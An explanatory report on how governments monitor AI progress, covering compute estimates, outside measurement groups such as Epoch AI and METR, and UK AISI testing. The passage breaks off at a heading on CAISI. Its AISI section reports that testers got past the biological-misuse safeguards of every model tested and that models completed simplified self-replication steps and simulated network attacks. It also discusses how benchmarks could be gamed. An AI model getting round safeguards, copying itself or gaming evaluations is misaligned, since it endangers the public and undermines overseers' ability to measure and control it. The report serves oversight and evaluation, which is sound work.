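# Government monitoring of AI progress: state capacity and reliance on outside forecasting groups

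## What governments want to know about AI and who measures it

Government monitoring of AI progress means repeatedly measuring what goes into AI systems and what comes out of them, whether the state does this itself or others do it on its behalf. States already monitor prices, traffic and disease in this way. Much of the public evidence on AI comes from a handful of non-governmental research groups, and officials often use these groups' charts and databases because they have none of their own. Several governments have started to build in-house capacity, meaning the staff, legal powers, data and tools they need to produce such figures themselves.

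### Compute, cost and capability

Compute means the chips, and the buildings full of them, on which developers train and run AI systems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A legislator who wants to place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, needs a way to distinguish them from other developers. Several laws use a compute threshold, typically 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The right threshold depends on how many developers will cross it over the next two years. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, a page on this outside group's donors and clients, says that, for example, the group can tell governments how many developers a threshold would affect, and that a law with a limited scope will have to raise its threshold. Compute also uses electricity, so the people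 who plan power supply need to know about it too.

Estimates of what a developer spends on an AI system differ in what they include. Some count only the chips and electricity for the final training run, while others add salaries, data and failed experiments. A science ministry needs the figure when it sets the size of research grants. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) suggested that governments estimate, at least roughly, what developers pay to train large systems. They argued that if the computing for a project becomes ten or a hundred times more expensive, the state should make sure it can fund some researchers at the new scale.

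Officials need to know what AI systems can do to decide when a safety rule should take effect. Capability evaluations are controlled tests of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, advises governments to let capability developments inform safety and security measures, and to decide in advance which observations would force a reassessment. One example is an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own. Under the report's approach, workforce policy can respond to effects that officials observe in the labour market.

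None of these quantities can substitute for another, because a developer with better methods gets more capability out of the same compute, and lower chip prices make a training run cheaper without changing its FLOP count.

### Measuring, estimating, testing and forecasting

Officials and journalists easily confuse four activities that rest on different evidence. To see how they differ, suppose a developer trains a new model on 50,000 chips for 100 days.

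The developer's engineers can measure the compute. Their logs record how many chips ran, for how long, and at what share of their rated speed, and the total follows from a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A 100-day training run (8.64 million seconds) on about 50,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, uses about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who obtains the training logs also has the measured figure. Anyone who repeats the estimate or measurement for every new model, using the same stated method, is monitoring AI progress.

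An analyst outside the company has no logs, so she must estimate the run's compute. She may have a building permit for the data centre, a remark by an executive and the published specifications of the chip. From these she might reasonably infer 25,000 chips at 35 per cent of their rated speed, which comes to 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than half the true figure, and it falls below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that the run actually exceeded. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, she would put the cost at $120 million instead of $240 million. Such an estimate is still useful to a grid planner, who can work with a range, but it is a poor basis for telling a company that a legal duty applies to it.

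Someone has to run a finished model to find out what it can do, because compute and cost figures don't show this. One common test gives the model a set of tasks, mostly in software, for which the testers know how long a skilled person needs. The result is a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, often 50 per cent. At that rate, a four-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person four hours, not that the model works for four hours. The tester needs access to the model, and the result applies only to the version, tools and effort used in that test. Developers keep changing their products after release, which is why Whittlestone and Clark wanted continual checks on deployed systems.

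A forecast is a claim about a future value, such as "There is a 70 per cent chance that some developer will exceed 10^27 FLOP before 2029." Nobody can check it until the event occurs or the date arrives. Sarma and colleagues sort forecasting methods into expert surveys, crowd platforms and prediction markets, models that project from compute trends, extrapolation of other measured trends, and scenarios. Projections from compute use estimates as inputs, so errors in those estimates carry over into the forecast.

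Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys one year apart, the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Framing the same question differently can shift the answer by ten to 15 years. The RAND report, which language models largely drafted under human direction and fact-checking, concludes that the direction of these changes is informative but the exact dates are not. It recommends that planners treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Few forecasts of advanced AI have come due, so there is also little evidence for judging the forecasters' accuracy.

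Whittlestone and Clark define "measurement" as any gathering of information that reduces uncertainty, which includes an outside analyst's guess. That definition is sensible for deciding what to study next, but the difference between a log and a guess matters a great deal for enforcement.

### The main outside groups

People often call these bodies forecasting groups, although two of the most important mainly measure, estimate and test.

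Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of machine-learning models. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it now maintains databases on chips, training compute, investment and data centres, runs its own tests of new models, and builds models of AI's effect on the economy. Its sources include figures that developers and third parties report, and its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes using permit data to track data centres. Most of its money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Epoch AI lists about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million received in October 2026. The listed gifts from all other donors total roughly $2.2 million, counting only those with a stated amount. Epoch AI also does paid work for public bodies and AI companies,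 including OpenAI. It acknowledges in *What is Epoch* that it was late to fully disclose OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It produces the best-known series of time horizons and has more recently studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended. METR's *Why donate?* lists a risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Donations from foundations and individuals pay for most of METR's work. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. Its funders include the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

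According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities on AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk, following the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Members of its AI panel answer repeated rounds of questions and explain their reasons in writing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. They found that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement among experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible to a minister who sees only the panel's median. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records two grants to the institute in February 2025, totalling $10.08 million over three years. A separate grant of about $1.07 million went to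 creating the AI panel.

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation that runs an online platform where anyone can submit a probability for a future event. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that the site combines all users' forecasts on a question into one, using weights that depend on time, and that users don't stake money. Metaculus reports that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen roughly 70 per cent of the time. That record covers only resolved questions, about half of the 10,357 on the site by Metaculus' count, and is weaker evidence of accuracy on dates decades away. Paying clients can commission tournaments or hire its professional forecasters, and Open Philanthropy gave it $2.75 million in 2024. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that AI entrants dominated the platform's summer 2026 tournament, the first time they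 had done so, which suggests human crowds may not keep their lead. One entrant, the London company Mantic, beat every human contestant and sells its forecasts.

The AI Futures Project models future AI capabilities and chip production and turns the results into scenarios with specific dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had the widest reach. The group also runs tabletop exercises in which participants play out a scenario. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, and one large individual donor. Unlike Epoch, which makes no policy recommendations, it has published a scenario illustrating what it wants US policymakers to do.

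### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, began a paper with examples of AI problems that had caught governments by surprise. Companies had spread facial recognition widely before governments looked into it, and the same had happened with deepfakes, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that may radicalise users. Officials got their information by convening experts now and then, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow. No state yet had an institute for testing general-purpose AI models; Britain and the United States founded theirs from 2023 on.

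They argue that the information was already available. Researchers had worked on the technologies for over a decade, publishing their papers openly and scoring their systems on shared tests such as ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. A government that had followed those scores could have anticipated commercial facial recognition and audited it earlier. This argument is convincing for computer vision, where research was public, but less so for a model whose developer keeps the training details private.

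Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure two broad things. One was the behaviour of systems already in use. Their model case began in 2018, when *Gender Shades*, an academic audit, found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and documented the disparities in about 1,200 additional pages of analysis. *Gender Shades* had itself built on a dataset and method that NIST had developed earlier. Both audits were periodic, and Whittlestone and Clark proposed producing such results continuously.

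The other was progress in research: counts of publications by field and country, benchmark scores, and the inputs of talent, data, compute and money. To measure compute, they proposed reading papers and working out how many operations each result had required. Where no good measure existed, the state could fund one. They gave the example of robotics, where results are hard to compare because laboratories work under such different physical conditions. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon had run a yearly robotics contest in picking and stowing items, but it then dropped the contest.

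They proposed dividing this work between the state and outside organisations. Governments would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as the combined datasets, search tools and indexes. Universities, companies and research institutes could take on work that needs deeper technical expertise, such as judging from new papers whether a field has made a breakthrough. They gave three reasons for keeping the core in-house. The results would fit the decisions officials face, the civil service would gain people who understand the technology, and the state could apply the same tools to new questions without depending on a supplier. They also warned that a measurement office could end up producing figures no department had asked for, so they advised small pilot projects, each with a named policy need.

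The proposal generally limited governments to what an ordinary customer could learn, without privileged access to companies' internal information, though it allowed for confidential exchange about security threats. That limit matters more now than it did then. A customer cannot see how much compute was used for an unreleased model, or for a released one whose developer publishes nothing.

They also predicted that if governments did not act, others would fill the gap, most likely bodies that companies paid for and that served narrow commercial interests. Outside bodies did fill it, but their money has come mainly from philanthropists, and companies contribute through commissions and free access. The paper's warning that projects at private institutions may be short-lived has held up better. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for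 forecasting that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Its forecasting programme had made the large grants to the Forecasting Research Institute.

### From reliance to monopoly

At one extreme, a government collects no data itself and relies on what outside groups publish. This is cheap and quick, but the government cannot check the figures and has no say in whether the groups keep updating them. A government that wants answers to its own questions can commission them. The European AI Office pays METR for help with methods of assessing loss-of-control risks, and both the Office and the British technology ministry have consulted Epoch AI. Much of the expertise then stays with the contractor, and the public may learn little. Epoch AI, for example, usually publishes its work but makes exceptions when governments consult it on sensitive topics.

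In Whittlestone and Clark's mixed model, the government owns the questions and the data, and outside groups do part of the work. A state can go further by requiring developers to report, employing its own testers and statisticians, and publishing the results, which outside groups then use and critique. At the extreme, the state has a monopoly on measurement. Companies report in confidence, the government publishes nothing, and independent researchers lose whatever access they had. Such a government might have better data on compute than anyone else, but nobody outside could tell it when the data were wrong. Sarma and colleagues argue for the opposite, with universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships each maintaining a lasting ability to check influential forecasting models. A government can also choose a different arrangement for each quantity it wants to measure.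 Only the developer has the compute logs, so a state that wants them needs a legal reporting duty or the company's goodwill, while any competent tester with an account and a budget can test a published model.

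## How official claims come to rest on a few outside datasets

Officials often see Epoch AI's data or METR's test results secondhand or thirdhand, in a brief that cites a paper that cites the data. By the time a figure reaches a minister, it may appear under the name of the United Nations or a government institute, even though the organizations that passed it on made no new measurements.

### Following the footnotes

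The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is a 2025 brief on how states could check one another's claims about advanced AI. As part of its first argument for verifying compute, the board, a group of independent scientists, wrote that the compute used to train frontier AI had roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. The footnote cites a spreadsheet that Epoch AI published in 2022 and its trends page from April 2023. The board lists both as last visited on 13 January 2024, so the newest data behind the claim were at least a year old when the brief was published. The board may have taken the reference from an earlier paper.

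The same six-month doubling time appears in the engineering literature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, uses it to argue that the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP will quickly become outdated, and adds that training compute grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Ansari's source is a paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. Heim had earlier worked on one of the first studies of compute trends with Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch AI's director, so this figure very probably comes from the same data. The two numbers don't quite match because of rounding. Doubling every six months for 13 years gives a factor of 67 million, while a factor of 350 million, about five times as large, requires doubling every five and a half months.

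In May 2026, AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reported a doubling time of 4.7 months on AISI's own cyber tests. As a second line of evidence, AISI cited METR's results on software tasks, which it said imply a doubling every 4.2 months. AISI explained in a footnote that it had calculated this figure itself, using METR's horizons at 80 per cent success, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview of late 2024 and leaving out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With Mythos Preview included, the doubling time is four months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* then reported the 4.2 months as METR's finding.

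AISI's refit is stronger evidence than a quotation of METR's result would be, because AISI chose the models and the starting date and could have reached a different answer. But the refit could not have revealed a faulty task in METR's tests, or a wrong figure for how long a person needs to complete a task.

Press reports also rely on a few outside datasets. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has about 20 million AI chips and that the number doubles roughly every nine months. An energy ministry that sees this estimate in several newspapers still has only one source for it.

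### Why three citations can be one piece of evidence

Suppose three groups each measure a doubling time with their own tests, and each is typically off by one month. Some will be too high and others too low, so the average of the three is typically off by only about 0.6 months. Now suppose that one group measures and two others repeat its number. The average is the same number, and it is still off by a month. For n estimates whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the rule is:

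variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

Averaging three unrelated estimates (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a third, while averaging three copies of the same estimate (ρ = 1) doesn't reduce it at all. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average would be about 0.8 months.

Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR, so a civil servant who finds the same trend on both websites has confirmed nothing. The research firm Lyptus Research provides a partly independent check. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it applied METR's method to its own cyber tests with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. A bad task at METR cannot have affected that result, but if human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an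 AI model, Lyptus, METR and AISI all share the problem.

The sources can also overlap in ways that the final figure does not show. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main estimate, that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times. Part of the evidence was progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many tests. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) soon reported the doubling to an American radio audience, and Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reported it to Swedish readers. A legislator who comes across all three accounts has heard of one assessment three times, and if she checks it against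 Epoch AI's index, she is partly checking it against its own input.

Forecasts also use this data. Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other famous charts of a coming AI take-off often use METR's concept and dataset. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member writes that the trend in METR's series up to 2025 pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making forecasts for the year, the writer already thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

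### Estimating training compute from outside

The UN's six-month doubling is a trend through many separate estimates, so it helps to see how uncertain one of them can be. Suppose an analyst believes that a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation (the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve). With 86,400 seconds in a day, she gets:

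100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The analyst probably doesn't know the utilisation or the length of the run. At 30 per cent and 60 days the result is 1.6 × 10^26, and at 50 per cent and 120 days it is 5.2 × 10^26. The high figure is more than three times the low one, and at a six-month doubling time the frontier would take about ten months to grow by that much. Every value in the range exceeds a threshold of 10^26. But if the developer used only half of the chips for this run, the range becomes 0.8 to 2.6 × 10^26, and the analyst can no longer tell whether the model exceeded the threshold.

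Trends are more reliable than single estimates. If the analyst assumes 40 per cent utilisation for every model and the true figure is always 30, all her totals are a third too high, but the doubling time is correct. The doubling time is wrong only if actual utilisation changes over the years while her assumption stays the same.

Analysts can also estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, without knowing what chips were used. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) of training data. OpenAI withheld both figures for GPT-4 in 2023, along with the hardware and the training compute, and most leading developers of closed models now do the same. In a post written with Google DeepMind policy staff, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. Epoch could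 not be certain that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o and had no public information about the extra compute, so it offered best guesses. In a similar comparison, it labelled its compute estimates speculative.

Epoch AI and the EU's AI Act also count training compute differently. Epoch AI adds up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which refines it. It leaves out the compute that other models use to generate synthetic training data, which the Act includes. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. If Epoch AI put a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its synthetic data had taken a quarter as much again, the total under the Act would be 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. A regulator relying on Epoch AI's estimate would wrongly place the model below the threshold,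 even if the estimate was accurate by Epoch AI's own definition.

Total training compute is also a weaker indicator of capability than it used to be. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training has since grown tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. o1 probably used less than 10 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o and had longer thinking time. It scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, so a government that tracked only total compute would have missed most of that change.

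### Errors in method

A state that adopts an outside group's number adopts its mistakes as well. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026 METR's fitting procedure also penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models pass most of the tasks in the set, so their success falls to half only near the longest tasks, and a flatter curve puts that point at a longer task time. On 20 March, METR (2026) explained that removing the penalty had cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Earlier models changed less, so the error had also made progress look a little faster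 than it was.

In the same post, METR tested other reasonable statistical choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which then had the longest time horizon.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Rough adjustment for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
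| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the horizon drops by three hours even though the altered record is better than the real one. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it falls more steeply and reaches 50 per cent sooner. All five results lie within METR's own confidence interval of five to 66 hours, reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). People tend to repeat the 12-hour figure without the interval. In January, one of the original study's main authors complained that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

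The curve chosen in METR's code can also change AISI's figure, a British government statistic. METR found that reasonable alternatives could raise recent models' 80 per cent horizons, the series AISI used, by up to 100 per cent. Over 18 months, a doubling time of 4.2 months amounts to 4.3 doublings. Doubling only the last model's horizon would raise that to 5.3 and shorten the doubling time to about 3.4 months, which is a crude upper bound on the effect.

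Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, after publishing it. A wrong answer in the key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem correctly, and repeating the test does not reveal the mistake.

We know about these errors because the groups published them, which is the best reply to these criticisms. METR also puts its analysis code and raw data online, which made AISI's refit possible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outsider's re-analysis of the public data, drew a reply from a statistician who works with METR and agreed with how the re-analysis handled the 80 per cent horizon. Few government departments expose their models to that sort of scrutiny. The openness is limited, with good reason, because about 85 per cent of the tasks are kept private so that developers can't train on them. *How to game the METR plot* argues that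 even the published topics make gaming easy, because only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range that mattered in 2025. When Opus 4.6 did unusually well on some public tasks, METR asked Anthropic about it, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

When METR corrects a number on its website, documents that used the old number aren't automatically corrected. Epoch AI can update its copy, but a brief already sent to member states will still contain the old number.

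Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers. METR concedes that its tasks are cleaner than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides a separate source of data. It estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. They therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, whereas eight months earlier METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 could do so on tasks of 12 hours. Naam concludes that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in practice. The comparison is loose because the models, the tasks and the way of judging success all differ, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures as they can check METR's. I would still expect any honest official estimate to reflect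 the disagreement.

### Gaps in the series

No outside group is obliged to keep measuring AI progress. On its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity, prioritizes evaluations that inform risk assessments, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. In early September 2026, the latest entry in the tracker's log was dated 8 May. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, each from a different company, were among the recent models without a time horizon.

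The entry of 8 May added Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had too few long tasks. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even so, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Good tasks are hard to produce, and an author of the original study, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made roughly the fewest it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

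METR published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The additions partly answer the critics, but they also change what METR measures. Anyone who wants a continuous series must now work out how the old and new results fit together, which statistical offices do routinely but which is extra work for a small nonprofit.

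METR does work quickly. Its evaluations usually take one to two weeks or slightly longer, and it published a time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 in the month the model was released. By contrast, the UN board was still citing data from early 2024 in 2025. Public ownership would not fix the shortage of long tasks either, since AISI, a government body, had only six tasks of eight hours or more in its cyber tests.

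### Access by consent

An outside group needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release or to study the company's internal data. METR told the US government in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) that it had evaluated systems such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with their developers, typically before release. It also asked the government to prepare for mandatory reports on large training runs, which a nonprofit has no power to require.

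With Anthropic's consent, METR got eleven weeks of access to the company's internal research data, Omni reports, but Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers go faster, which is plausible, but readers can't verify it. Omni reports that there have been calls for at least the US Congress to see the full version.

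METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing and roughly where, which they can't do with most company reports. But outsiders can't redo the analysis, and it has no open data like those that make METR's time horizons easy to check.

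Governments are not necessarily better placed. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 95 per cent of the donations that Epoch AI lists with an amount, so data series that governments use could end if that foundation changed its priorities. AISI also uses public money to help fund METR, whose results it has cited in support of its own. Nothing suggests that this influenced the numbers, and anybody can rerun AISI's calculation, but an auditor would want the relationship stated next to the figure.

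Company money raises a more serious problem. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI used the benchmark to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, a government that quoted the scores before Epoch AI belatedly disclosed the arrangement in full could not have known that one of the companies had paid for the test. Epoch AI's post on compute, written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, is a milder case. Epoch AI disclosed the collaboration in the first line, so readers can account for Google's interest in how regulators count compute.

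A ministry can protect itself by comparing results from groups with different funders and data, such as METR's benchmark results and OpenAI's internal figures, and asking why they differ.

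## What government testing institutes can measure

A government that doesn't want to depend on METR or Epoch AI for figures on AI capability can set up its own testing institute. Britain's institute, AISI, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the new name reflects a more focused remit (Beaumont, 2025). The American institute, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has changed its name twice. It is part of NIST, the standards agency that tested facial recognition systems in 2019.

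### How a test becomes a trend

AISI's testers start with a fixed set of tasks. The main cyber set consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. They range from tasks for a beginner with some technical background to ones for a specialist with at least ten years' experience. AISI keeps the details of its riskier tests secret to prevent misuse.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. For the cyber tasks, AISI needs to know how long an expert would take, so it has timed people on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

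The testers then run each new model on the same tasks. For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, each model normally made ten attempts at every task. A model that succeeds in three of the ten has a success rate of 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. AISI calculates the margin of error from how much the success rates vary:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates / √(number of tasks)

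Suppose a test has 50 tasks and the standard deviation of scores across tasks is 0.4. The standard error is then about 0.057, so a score of 50 per cent could easily be six percentage points too high or too low. Giving the model more attempts at each task would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. Halving the standard error would take 200 tasks.

Finally, the analysts fit a curve through the best results at each date. For time horizons they use an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time. With only two models, the calculation would be:

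doubling time = months between the models / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

If one model had a horizon of 15 minutes and another, 16 months later, had a horizon of one hour, the horizon doubled twice, or once every eight months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in two years. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would grow 34-fold over the same period.

Testers also have to keep test conditions the same from one model to the next, including the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. In one experiment, AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised a model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. If an institute improves its scaffold between models, part of any rise in scores will come from its engineers' work rather than from better models.

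### The Frontier AI Trends Report

According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report brought together two years of tests on more than 30 systems. These are some of its main results, taking the best model at each date:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
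|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | under 5 per cent, late 2023 | over 40 per cent |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | under 9 per cent, late 2023 | about 50 per cent |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5 per cent, early 2023 | over 60 per cent |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40 per cent below experts, 2022 | 60 per cent above experts |

AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level cyber task. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time.

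The model's 60 per cent lead over the biology experts is relative: the experts scored 38 per cent, so the model scored about 61 per cent and still lost many of the marks. A separate study tested whether AI helps non-experts write a feasible laboratory protocol. The odds of success were 4.7 times higher for those who used a frontier model than for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54 per cent in the AI group. This result is closer to what a biosecurity official needs than a score on questions, though it does not show that non-experts could carry out the experiment successfully.

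AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. This took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Both attacks targeted safeguards against biological misuse, the area developers defend most heavily. Basic, widely known methods worked on some other recent systems, so these two times are a best case for the industry.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that it "should not be read as a forecast". A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the report doesn't assess the real-world risks of AI today either. The self-replication tests show why, because they cover simplified versions of the separate steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and models did better on the early steps than on the later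 ones. A model that managed each of four steps 60 per cent of the time would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, if success on one step didn't affect the next, and it would also have to avoid detection. The government still intends the findings to inform policy decisions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Other errors may lead AISI to underestimate what models can do. It often can't fine-tune a model (train it further for a specific job), and it doesn't give models as much computing time as they could use. AISI may also have underestimated the pace of progress. For some older models, it tested an updated version but plotted the result at the original release date, which puts the early part of the curve too high and makes the rise look slower than it was.

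Despite all this testing, AISI relied on outside groups in two parts of the report. To show how persuasion grows with training compute, it used Epoch AI's compute estimates for models whose developers don't publish the figure. To measure how far open models trailed closed ones, it used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which gave a gap of four months, and METR's tasks, which gave a gap of up to eight months. Outsiders can't easily check AISI's results against METR's because the report doesn't name the models. AISI says it left the names out because it wanted to show general trends, not compare companies, though its 2026 publications do name models.

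### When models outgrow the tests

AISI's estimate of the cyber doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later figure concerns tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, those were tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Because the fit uses few models, AISI repeated it with each one left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and five months, so no single model produced the acceleration.

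Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. Like METR, AISI had run short of tasks long enough to make the best models fail.

The horizons can be calculated only because every model is limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed too often for a horizon to be measured. The limit makes models comparable, and growth rates calculated from the horizons are useful. But the horizons themselves are too short. An official would be wrong to read "16 minutes" as the longest job an attacker could give the model, since an attacker can pay for more tokens.

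AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The Trends Report found that models could often complete the easiest early part of one range but seldom the next parts. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

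Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. With six successes in ten, the true rate could be from about 26 to 88 per cent, and with three, from 7 to 65 per cent. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. These results are good evidence that AI can attack a small, poorly protected company once it is inside the network, but weak evidence about a well-defended bank. The improvement came from an update to an existing model, so an institute that tests each model only once, when it comes out, would have missed it.

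### CAISI's measurements

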